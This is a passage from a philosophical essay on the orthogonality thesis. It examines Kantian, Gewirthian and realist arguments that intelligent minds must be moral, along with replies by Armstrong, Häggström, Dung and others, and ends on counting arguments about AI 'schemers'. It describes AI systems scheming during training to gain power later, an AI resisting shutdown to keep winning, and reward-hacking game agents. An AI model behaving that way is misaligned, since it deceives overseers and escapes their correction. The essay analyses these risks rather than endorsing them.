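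Suppose a man with toothache knows that a dentist would stop the pain but is too frightened to go. We would say that he has a reason to go and that fear is preventing him from acting on it. Korsgaard accepts that a reason must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as they are rational. If somebody showed that reason requires us to help others, a mind's lack of any urge to help would be evidence that the mind wasn't fully rational, not evidence against the requirement.

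This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unmoved paper-clip maximizer refutes Kant, but it doesn't support Kant's view. In *Reason and Practical-Regret*, Wahrenberger objects that Korsgaard's condition is trivial because it rules out no theory of practical reason. A fanatic could claim that reason requires everyone to make paper clips, and explain our lack of motivation to do so as a failure of rationality.

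Korsgaard also uses "rational" more broadly than the readers who defined sanity by true conclusions. She notes in *The Activity of Reason* that people call someone rational when that person's beliefs and actions conform to rational principles, which traditionally include principles of practical reason as well as logic. A Kantian therefore needs to show that one of these practical principles is moral.

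### From valuing anything to valuing everyone

Korsgaard attempted this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She begins with the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. A tired nurse may want to go home early and then decide that the wish isn't a good enough reason to leave her patients. Korsgaard thinks we answer such questions by relying on descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as nurse, parent or friend.

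You could give up any one of these roles, but if you gave them all up, you would have no reasons to act. You need reasons because you are the kind of creature that steps back from its desires, which is what Korsgaard means by your humanity. She concludes that if you value anything, you must value your humanity, because your other values depend on it.

She then has to extend the argument from your humanity to other people's. She argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If you are standing on a stranger's foot and he asks you to move, you normally take his pain as a reason for you to move, not just as information about what he wants. If reasons work like this, you can't treat your own humanity as a source of reasons and ignore his.

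A paper-clip maximizer could resist the argument at two points. It may never step back from its goal in the way the argument requires. Like the AI that judged every change to itself by counting tulips, it might examine its plans very carefully without asking whether clips are worth making. It could also treat the stranger's request purely as information for predicting whether he will push it.

Korsgaard could answer that such a machine isn't responding to reasons at all, and so isn't an agent in her sense. Her argument would then leave this powerful machine's behaviour unexplained, because it covers only what agents must value.

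### Gewirth's derivation

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to derive morality from even less. He asks only that you act for a purpose and can reason about what follows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* traces the argument to his book *Reason and Morality* (1978). In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. I act for some purpose.

2. So I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I want to achieve it.

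3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.

4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.

5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other agents ought not to interfere with them.

6. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.

7. So I must accept that every agent has the same right. **(This is the step that critics most often reject.)**

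Gewirth concluded that anyone who violates other people's basic rights contradicts something they are committed to as an agent. If he was right, a paper-clip maximizer that killed people for their iron would be making a logical mistake.

The sixth step prevents special pleading. Suppose the maximizer claims a right to freedom only because it is unusually intelligent. It would then have to accept that it would lose the right if it became less intelligent. But a less intelligent maximizer would still need freedom to make clips, so it would still have to claim the right. Being an agent must therefore be a sufficient reason for the claim, and people are agents too.

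In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth explains that the right in step 5 is only "prudential", because the agent bases it on its own needs. It becomes moral when the agent has to grant the same right to everyone. Critics reply that an agent can generalise a prudential claim without becoming moral. A runner who wants to win must admit that her rival has an equally good reason to want to win, but she doesn't have to slow down. Likewise, the maximizer can admit that people have reasons to resist it and still pursue its goal.

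A critical study that shares Gewirth's title, *Reason and Morality*, makes a related objection. It argues that Gewirth's step depends on a controversial view of reasons for action, and that on a serious rival view he can't show that reason requires concern for others without assuming that it does. On that rival view, which the runner example suggests, a reason for you need not be a reason for me.

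Other critics object to earlier steps. Alasdair MacIntyre objected to step 5 because needing something is different from having a right to it. A patient may need a new heart to achieve anything at all, but it doesn't obviously follow that she must claim a right to one. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) addresses the less-discussed question of why a prudent agent should claim what agents in general need instead of what its own purposes require. A paper-clip maximizer, for example, might care more about wire than about freedom. The paper argues that prudence, properly understood, requires an agent to identify with the role of an agent in general.

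### What a computer check of the proof shows

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and tested it with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. They weren't trying to defend his theory. They found that the conclusion follows, but only with premises he hadn't stated.

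One added premise is that if something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and possible, then it ought to happen. This premise goes from what is good from one agent's point of view to an "ought" that isn't tied to that agent. Someone who thinks that my needs create an "ought" only from my point of view will reject it. The formal version therefore makes the disagreement easier to locate but doesn't settle it.

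Another premise is that if somebody successfully interferes with your well-being, you can't have it, and if you can't have it, somebody is interfering. The second half is surprising, because a drought could ruin your well-being without anyone interfering. A proof assistant can verify that a conclusion follows from premises like these, but not that a rational mind must accept them.

### Would a proof restrain an AI?

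In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, András Kornai (2014) hoped a formal proof would protect us from AIs with dangerous goals. No AI, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Kornai wanted to bind AIs to Gewirth's principle in the same way. He wrote that an error-free version would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any AI able to understand it. *Safety without alignment* (2023) likewise holds that if we accept the argument, the principle binds every human and every artificial general intelligence.

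The two kinds of limit differ, though, because nobody can square the circle, while people violate one another's rights every day. Gewirth's proof would show only that those who do so contradict themselves. Kornai acknowledges this problem, remarking that the pain of self-contradiction is fairly mild and that many agents live with it. He also repeats the philosopher Robert Nozick's point that a philosopher can offer only rational reasons for being rational.

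Kornai discusses a second difficulty. Even an AI that followed the principle perfectly would have to recognise us as agents. People poison termites without much hesitation, and people who wanted to deny others their rights have often declared them subhuman. An AI might decide that our purposes are too simple to count.

In a later talk, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) suggested that agents of the relevant kind are easy to detect because they have to declare themselves, and that by doing so they submit to Gewirth's principle. But a paper-clip maximizer could avoid declaring itself, or could do so to gain people's trust and get more wire.

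### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

Many moral realists don't think morality needs a proof that would persuade every rational agent. They hold that cruelty is wrong whether or not anyone can be argued out of it. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* argues that realism about value could survive even if people's responses to value were irreconcilable in principle. It admits that this argument won't convert anyone who isn't already a realist.

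This reply allows moral claims to be true even if some minds reject them. But if a perfectly intelligent mind could miss the moral facts, perhaps we are missing them too. A realist needs to explain how people can recognise these facts, as well as why the facts hold even when a mind fails to recognise them.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would happily book an agonising operation for next Tuesday, although he will mind the pain as much as anyone once the day arrives. The example is meant to show that we can recognise at least some facts about what is worth wanting.

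Parfit imagined a man who does not mind the prospect of agony if it will happen on a future Tuesday. The man has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it, so Hume would have nothing to criticise. Parfit criticised the desire itself, because the day of the week is no reason to mind agony less. If he was right, a mind can reason well about facts and means and still be irrational in what it wants.

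The example may be less simple than it looks. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a reading on which the man's preferences change at midnight. Sharon Street, the philosopher who made the argument about evolution and moral truth, pointed out that he would then work against himself. On Monday he would try to make sure the operation happened the next day, and on Tuesday he would do everything he could to escape it. We might call him irrational because of this conflict rather than because ignoring Tuesdays is itself irrational. Chappell proposes a different reading and rejects Street's defence of the man.

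A paper-clip maximizer has no conflict of this kind, because it wants clips on Tuesday as much as on Monday. A realist could still call its goal arbitrary, arguing that if the day of the week can't make agony unimportant, bending a piece of wire can't make it precious. But people also make distinctions that an outsider might find arbitrary, such as caring more about their own children than about other people's. The realist needs some knowledge of what matters before saying which distinctions are unreasonable.

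### Coherent eccentrics

In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street argues that people with very strange values may be making no mistake. She calls them "ideally coherent eccentrics". They know the relevant facts, reason faultlessly and have fully consistent values. One is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to torture people. Another wants to spend his life counting blades of grass.

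Street thinks that what you have reason to do depends on your own values and what follows from them. Real people who say they care only about counting blades of grass usually care about other things too, so we can appeal to those, but a truly coherent grass-counter has no other values to appeal to. She thinks such characters seem irrational partly because we imagine them as odd human beings, when they would be more like aliens.

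This fits Yudkowsky's warning about putting ourselves in another mind's place. But it also means that if Caligula is fully coherent, Street can't say he has a reason to stop torturing people, though she can say the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him. Many realists find this inadequate because they are more confident that Caligula has a reason to stop than they are in any theory about where reasons come from.

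Our reactions to these characters are weak evidence for either side, because they rest on an intuition we formed by dealing with humans. Street has to persuade us to discount that intuition, while her opponents rely on it where it may not apply.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Gewirth both try to derive morality from what being an agent involves. Views that base norms on the nature of agency are called constitutivist. In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) objects that even if such a derivation worked, someone could ask why they should be an agent. In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) credits Korsgaard and David Velleman with much of constitutivism's growing popularity.

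Enoch's objection is easiest to see in a game. Suppose you can't really play chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent. Someone who moves the pieces to make pretty patterns might reply, "Fine, I'm not playing chess. I'm playing shmess." To criticise her, you would need a reason for her to play chess. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If you tell the shmagent that agents must value humanity, it can reply that it isn't an agent and doesn't mind not being one.

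Constitutivists often answer that agency is a game you can't decline to play, because if you ask for a reason to be an agent, you are already deliberating about what to do, as agents do. But being unable to leave a game doesn't automatically give you a reason to care about winning it. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess, for example, may still not care who wins.

*The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated Enoch's objection because both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's norm comes from. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents genuine reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, parents may have strong reasons to look after their children even if they had no particular reason to become parents.

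These replies are promising when applied to agents, but they offer less protection from a powerful shmagent. It could keep steering the world towards paper clips without asking for a reason or winning the debate. An optimization process could do this without being an agent in Korsgaard's sense.

### Is a coherent paper-clip maximizer irrational?

To show that the maximizer is irrational, a Kantian must find something it can't avoid accepting if it plans at all, and derive concern for others from that. Gewirth chose a good starting point, since almost any planner needs to be free to act. The doubtful step in his argument is the one from the maximizer's need for freedom to a claim on everybody else. Korsgaard's argument has a similar gap between valuing your own humanity and valuing a stranger's.

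A realist like Parfit can accept that the maximizer is consistent and still hold that what it wants isn't worth wanting. But the realist has to explain how we know this, and why our knowledge is more than a human preference for human concerns.

Those who think the maximizer could be fully rational also need an argument, one showing that rationality requires nothing of final goals except coherence. One reader of Hallquist's post complained that people call a single obsession in a human "monomania", not the height of sanity. But a human obsession usually damages other things the person cares about, such as health and friends, while a maximizer has no other final goals to damage.

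Beliefs are a harder problem for this side. Another reader contrasted them with goals by citing a theorem of the economist Robert Aumann. If two ideally rational people start with the same prior and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must match. No similar theorem shows that rational people must share a goal. Someone replied that the theorem assumes a common prior, and asked why we should expect all rational minds to have the same prior while letting each have its own goals.

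Street's defenders could answer that reason doesn't fix a single prior either. They would then have to accept coherent eccentrics about facts as rational, including a creationist who has updated correctly on all the evidence from a very strange prior. If they instead call this creationist irrational, they admit that rational beliefs must be more than coherent, and they must explain why rational goals need only be coherent.

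## How far did these claims support the orthogonality thesis?

In the 2012 paper where he named the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom begins by asking the reader to imagine a space of all possible minds in which humans form "a small and fairly tight cluster". The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but he calls them close neighbours in this space. If you saw their brains side by side, you might not know which was whose.

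Bostrom also borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if any creature would find her attractive. Bostrom adds that an AI could be stranger than any alien. An alien would at least have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury or its young.

His separate argument for the thesis itself is that a search for the best means can serve any end. The map is only a warning against assuming that an AI will have human motives. That warning would be sound even if the thesis were false, because an AI that could not have just any goal could still lack ours.

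### Five claims of increasing strength

People who cite Yudkowsky's 2008 posts in support of the orthogonality thesis may have any of several claims in mind. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Do the 2008 arguments establish it? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| For any moral argument, some possible mind rejects it | Yes | Nothing |
| For any moral argument, some very intelligent mind rejects it | Nearly | A reason to think that rejecting it is compatible with great intelligence |
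| For almost any final goal, some possible and very intelligent mind has it | No | An argument that intelligence can serve almost any goal |
| People could build such minds | No | A way of building them |
| People probably will build such minds | No | Evidence about how developers make AIs |

The argument from alteration, in which somebody changes a mind's response to one argument, proves the weakest claim and comes close to proving the next weakest. The altered mind behaves exactly like the original except after hearing that argument, so if the original is very intelligent, the altered one should be too. You could deny this only by saying that rejecting the argument is a serious failure of intelligence.

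Even if no argument compels every possible mind, it is harder to establish the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A mind that rejects one argument for kindness may still spend its life helping people. Yudkowsky's point about the number of possible minds doesn't help, because opponents of the thesis doubt that a highly intelligent mind could care only about paper clips.

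Even if such a mind is possible, we might not be able to build it, because we can know that something is possible without knowing how to make it. And even if we could build it, we might not want to.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people of defending the claim that high intelligence and bad goals could in theory go together, and then concluding that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. The accusation is fair against anyone who relies only on the 2008 arguments. In his 2013 paper, Armstrong tries to supply some of what those arguments lack.

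### What someone who denies the thesis has to believe

Armstrong leaves moral realism aside because philosophers disagree about what it means and no experiment can currently settle the matter. He asks instead which goals an AI could have. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals would cripple any mind that had them, such as a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe. He excludes such goals and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other.

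Armstrong begins with AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can build. You can turn any measurable goal into a reward, and AIXI will pursue that reward about as well as anything could. To extend the argument to machines that could exist, he imagines a being that could not exist, with similarly unlimited resources, that wants some goal G. It tries to design an AI that could run in our universe and would achieve as much of G as possible. If it succeeds, an efficient AI with goal G can exist.

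So if you think no efficient AI could have goal G, you also have to think that:

- this unlimited designer would fail;
- a highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with huge resources and a million years to try;
- no pattern of rewards could train one, and no environment could make one evolve;
- a human society that was determined to achieve G would itself be unable to do so.

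Armstrong considers these beliefs extraordinarily strong, especially the last. He derives them all from the denial that such an AI can exist, so they aren't independent evidence against his opponents. A determined opponent could accept the whole list, but it does show how much the denial commits them to believing.

An opponent could also say that people in a society devoted to paper clips might really want wages or safety, so clips would be nobody's final goal. Armstrong can reply that a society that always ends up making clips has that goal itself, because he counts something as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. This is a loose use of "goal", but it covers what would matter to anyone who obstructed the clip-making.

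### Could people build them?

For AIs about as intelligent as humans, Armstrong starts with the goals people already have, which range from a saint's to a serial killer's. He thinks we could build an AI with any goal that a person has had, perhaps by copying that person's brain in software.

He would extend the range by putting a gunman and a hostage inside one AI. The gunman is a simple program that measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system when there is too little. The hostage is intelligent and wants above all to avoid punishment. A real hostage is no less clever at gunpoint, and will work hard at whatever the gunman wants.

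For AIs far more intelligent than us, his best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if somebody took a particular action. You could attach an oracle to a less intelligent AI that wants G. The second AI would ask about each possible action and choose the one that led to the most G, so the pair would pursue G with superhuman skill. Similarly, you can use a chess engine to lose on purpose by always playing the move it rates lowest. Anyone who thinks superintelligent AIs can have only a few goals must therefore hold that nobody could build an oracle.

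Armstrong also considers the view that every superintelligent AI we design will end up with one of a small set of goals, whatever we intend. On this view, designers who tried to stop their AI from abandoning a goal outside that set would nearly always fail, even if they had planned for the danger.

These arguments are much closer to engineering than anything in the 2008 posts, but they rely on brain copies and oracles, which nobody had built. Armstrong says the arguments make it more likely, but don't prove, that we could build such AIs. He also expects real teams to aim for a narrow range of goals. For them, he thinks, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

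### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The thesis became important mainly as part of a larger argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set it out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.

2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, meaning that it might wipe us out.

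Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first it means general intelligence, the whole range of abilities that humans have. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. (Banks lend money, and rivers have banks, but rivers don't have anything that lends money.)

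They don't think instrumental intelligence alone would make an AI an existential risk. A chess program can beat any human and threaten nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. It would become dangerous only if it could reason about things outside the game and notice, for instance, that more electricity would help it win. But they argue that a system able to do that should also be able to consider whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

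Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first realisation but not the second.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider both thoughts but would accept only the first. If "important" means "helpful for winning at Go", nothing is more important than winning, and an intelligent system would avoid the false belief that something is. If "important" means something else, such as reducing suffering, the program could agree that other things are more important in that sense and not care. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for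 both premises.

One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports the orthogonality thesis. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who follows orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who may choose to lose a battle to win the war. The general takes a wider view than the soldier, but only to win, and she doesn't ask whether the other side deserves to win.

Müller and Cannon are right, though, that people sometimes revise even their deepest goals. Häggström suggests that we do this partly because we aren't sure what our final goals are, or whether we have any, so we try different ones until one suits us. A paper-clip maximizer wouldn't have this uncertainty. He admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal.

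The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Müller and Cannon accept that a very capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Where could a changing goal end up?

Häggström follows a suggestion from Armstrong and pictures an AI's final goal as moving along a path through the space of possible goals. The important question is then how many goals the path could end at.

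All sufficiently intelligent AIs might end up with the same goal. This would happen if some morality were objectively true, any such AI could discover it, and any AI that discovered it had to act on it. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute all three parts. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, most goals are possible end points, so an AI could keep almost any goal its designers gave it.

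There might also be a moderate number of end points. Rain that falls on a mountain range may reach one of several lakes, depending on which side of a ridge it lands. Designers then couldn't give an AI whatever final goal they liked. They would have to find out which end points were good for us and start the AI where it would reach one of them. Häggström also mentions that the path might never settle.

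This improves on Yudkowsky's map, which shows where minds are but not how they might change. Häggström offers no evidence about the number of end points. He also points out that a single end point might be no comfort. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, an AI that acted on this truth would have reason to turn all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

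Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, suggests that a superintelligent AI that reasons about morality might instead adopt several conflicting goals and be unable to act. He calls this a realistic possibility and draws no firm conclusion. Such paralysis would probably not protect us for long, because an AI that did nothing would be useless to its developers, who would keep changing it until it did something.

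### Would a more intelligent AI discover what is right?

A forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues for a version of the single end point. It argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, they will tend to believe those too. Since believing that something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it, the post concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

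The post concedes that this does not refute Yudkowsky's weaker claim, since a brilliant paper-clip maker could still exist somewhere in mind design space. It disputes Armstrong's claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little.

A commenter objected that tendencies like these may be weak, and that other factors may work against them. Arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose that, among possible AIs, true moral beliefs had a correlation of 0.6 with intelligence and 0.6 with good goals. The correlation between intelligence and good goals could still be anything from −0.28 to 1. It could be negative if, for example, intelligence also made an AI better at keeping a bad goal that its moral beliefs might otherwise weaken.

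A realist could strengthen the argument by comparing morality with mathematics. An AI able to take over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, and nobody discovers mathematical truths by observation either. If the AI can find mathematical truths by thinking, perhaps it can find moral ones. But mistakes in mathematics often lead to contradictions, which a clever AI could detect, whereas a paper-clip maximizer's goals don't seem to contradict one another.

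The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), is willing to grant that a superintelligent AI would be excellent at moral reasoning and might write the best ethics papers in the world. But the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not moral reasoning, and an AI that wants only clips usually has no more reason to change its goal than the AI that wanted only tulips.

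This reply assumes that only an AI's existing goals can motivate it, which is the most controversial step in the Humean case for an indifferent but rational mind. Dung recognises this, so he also considers moral internalism. If internalism and realism are both true, and a superintelligent AI would know the moral truths, then the AI must, it seems, be at least somewhat motivated to act on them.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism.

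He answers that internalism is a view about when to call something a moral judgement, not about what a judgement will cause. If an AI said "Killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paper clips, an internalist could treat it like the amoralist and deny that it had made a genuine moral judgement, though Dung remarks that this is not comforting.

Dung thinks a better objection to the thesis would show that an AI can't acquire certain abilities without having certain goals. Current methods give some evidence against that claim. Developers can train game-playing systems to maximise almost any score, and some systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing the game properly. But Dung leaves open whether such a wide choice of rewards could also produce an AI that is good at many complex real-world tasks.

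### Do people expect a smarter machine to be kinder?

Yudkowsky's old opponents thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would become good by itself. In nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants, Myers and Everett found that many members of the public make a similar inference (*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*).

In one study, 695 people in the UK read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI as extremely high in intelligence, and others that the rating was very low. The rest read about high or low morality instead. People who read about high intelligence gave higher morality ratings on a seven-point scale than people who read about low intelligence, although neither group had read anything about how Tom or OmegaAI behaved.

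In another study, people considered a scenario in which either a pill greatly increased Tom's intelligence or a machine learning breakthrough greatly increased OmegaAI's. They expected both to become more moral, but the expected increase was 0.89 points larger for the AI.

These results might only mean that people reasonably expect an intelligent AI to understand morality better. So Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing our moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they were. After reading that intelligence had increased, 362 people raised their ratings of moral competence by about 2.4 points. They also raised their ratings of moral motivation, by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom.

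In the study with the pill, participants thought OmegaAI was less dangerous when it became more moral, but not when it became more intelligent, which means they were not simply complacent. They also knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except its intelligence, so they may have been guessing.

Their guess could even be right about present AIs. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, and attribute this largely to developers' safety work. The orthogonality thesis allows for this correlation. The danger is that people who credit the agreement to intelligence itself may keep trusting AIs whose developers have skipped that work.

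### Would competition eliminate the paper-clip maker?

A 2026 forum post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts everything Yudkowsky claimed in 2008, including that strange minds are possible, that no argument compels every mind, and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. It denies only that a self-improving AI is likely to keep a goal as crude as making paper clips.

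The post follows the British philosopher Nick Land in arguing that competition favours minds that value intelligence for its own sake. A paper-clip maximizer has to work out again what counts as a paper clip each time its understanding of physics changes, and it has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that simply wants to become more intelligent doesn't have this extra work.

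The obvious reply is that a paper-clip maximizer can also pursue intelligence, as a means to more clips. The post accepts this, but says that even a small disadvantage could matter in a long competition. How long it would take to matter depends on the growth rates and starting resources. Suppose the rival's resources grow by 10% a year and the maximizer's by 9.9%. If they start equal, the rival will have about 10% more after a century and two and a half times as much after a thousand years. If the maximizer starts with ten times as much, the rival will need about 2,500 years to catch up, and the maximizer may destroy it long before then.

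The post calls this early victory the crux of the dispute. It argues that even an AI without rivals would need to keep thinking hard to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unknown threats. These needs give the winner a reason to remain intelligent, but without competitors it faces much less pressure to stop wanting paperclips.

One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence. The commenter argued that ants are extremely successful, and that small programs might defeat a few brilliant minds by replicating with few resources and copying one another's tricks. Someone replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

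The post also describes evidence that would count against its argument, such as highly capable models that keep their original training targets even as their understanding of the world changes greatly. This makes the argument easier to test than most about the orthogonality thesis. But its author doesn't expect the winning AIs to be kind, since an AI that valued only intelligence could still want the iron in our bodies to make computers instead of paper clips.

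## Does the number of possible minds tell us which ones will be built?

A counting argument infers that we will probably get an X because there are more possible Xs than Ys. One example is the argument that the AIs we build will probably be unlike us because nearly all possible minds are unlike ours. Some counting arguments work. If a bag holds 99 black marbles and one white one, somebody who picks a marble without looking will probably pick a black one. If they look first, you can infer very little about their choice from how many marbles of each color are in the bag.

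### Who made the inference?

Yudkowsky did not argue in 2008 that the number of possible minds shows which ones will be built. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* gives no probability that anyone will build a particular kind of mind. In his 2006 draft, he had described humanity's task as choosing a particular optimization process that we have good reason to think will be beneficial, rather than predicting what an arbitrary AI would do.

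Some readers tried to get odds from the size of the space. In *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012), a LessWrong discussion of the old post, one reader said they thought of the passage about the trillion bits whenever people mentioned AIs that torture simulated people, and asked how likely such AIs were. Another answered that the odds had almost nothing to do with how much of mind design space these AIs occupy, and that somebody would have to create one deliberately or make a small mistake while trying to build a friendly AI.

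MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) came closer to making the inference. It claims that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we consider worthwhile, since it would be unlikely to happen to want a diverse civilization whose members lead interesting lives. But this claim covers only AIs with random preferences, and the same article says that people could build a friendly AI with enough work and cleverness. To predict a catastrophe, you also have to claim that an AI built without this work will have preferences about as bad for us as random ones.

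Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, accuses MIRI of relying on a random draw all along. Gyges concedes that the 2008 post never explicitly states that we will draw a mind at random, but considers the 2013 article "pretty conclusive" evidence. Gyges also cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI will share our preferences, however developers train it. Gyges thinks this phrase makes sense only if they are comparing the sizes of two sets of minds.

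That is a guess about how they reached their conclusion. The book's website instead gives the reason that an AI could perform well in training in many ways. This is also a counting argument, but it counts only the minds that would do well in training. Most of the recent dispute is about this narrower count.

### What a count leaves out

To get from a number of minds to a probability, you need a probability measure. This gives each possible mind a probability, and all the probabilities add up to one. The probability that an AI will be friendly is then

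P(friendly) = the sum of the probabilities of all the friendly minds

Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs and ten are friendly. If all of them are equally likely, the chance of getting a friendly one is 1%. But if the developers' methods make each friendly design 1,000 times as likely as each unfriendly one, the chance is

(10 × 1,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000 + 990) = 91%

If their methods make each friendly design only a tenth as likely as each unfriendly one, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The number of designs is the same in all three cases.

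People who judge which minds will be built by counting the possible ones are using the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on what counts as one possibility.

### Three ways to draw a random chord

In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described a problem that shows why this matters. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. If you draw a chord at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

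| How you choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them | If you turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the second point must fall between the other two corners, on a third of the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius | The point must be less than halfway from the centre to the edge | 1/2 |
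| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord | The point must fall within a smaller circle that has half the radius, and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

The second and third methods both choose the chord's midpoint, and both give a long chord if that point is close enough to the centre. They give different answers because half the points on a radius are close enough, but only a quarter of the points in the circle are.

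You could build a machine for each method. One might spin a pointer twice, another might slide a ruler along a radius, and a third might throw darts blindly. Each answer in the table is correct for one machine, but the question has no single answer if you don't know which machine drew the chord.

In May 2026, a forum post used Bertrand's paradox to criticise counting arguments about AI. It compared descriptions of mind design space to maps of the world. On some maps, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, which is really about 14 times as big. Similarly, friendly minds may seem rare or common depending on whether you count programs, behaviours or goals.

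### Nearly all the functions that fit the data are wrong

The AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024) made the best-known attack on counting arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticized an argument about "schemers" in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can later gain power for its own purposes. According to the argument, almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, but an AI that gets high scores without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so we should expect training to produce a schemer unless something else makes that less likely.

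Belrose and Pope replied with a parody of the same structure. A neural network can do well on its training examples by learning the general pattern or by memorising the answers. A network that memorises can do anything on new examples, so there are far more ways to memorise than to learn the pattern. By the same reasoning, we should expect training to produce networks that fail on anything new.

They illustrated this with a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. The network saw only 992 problems in training. The number of functions that get all 992 right and give any answers whatever to the rest is

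19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

If you picked one of these functions at random, it would get about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 problems right. The fraction that would get more than half right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. Yet trained networks learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

The parody also implies that larger networks will do worse on new problems, because they can represent more functions and most of those are bad. In practice, wider networks usually do better, though many researchers once expected them to do worse.

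Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, and ordinary training avoids these functions even when they are nearby. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately spoiled some networks by also rewarding them for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The spoiled networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored under 53% on a new test, where guessing would score 50%. A normally trained network scored 98.5%, although its weights were quite close to those of the spoiled networks.

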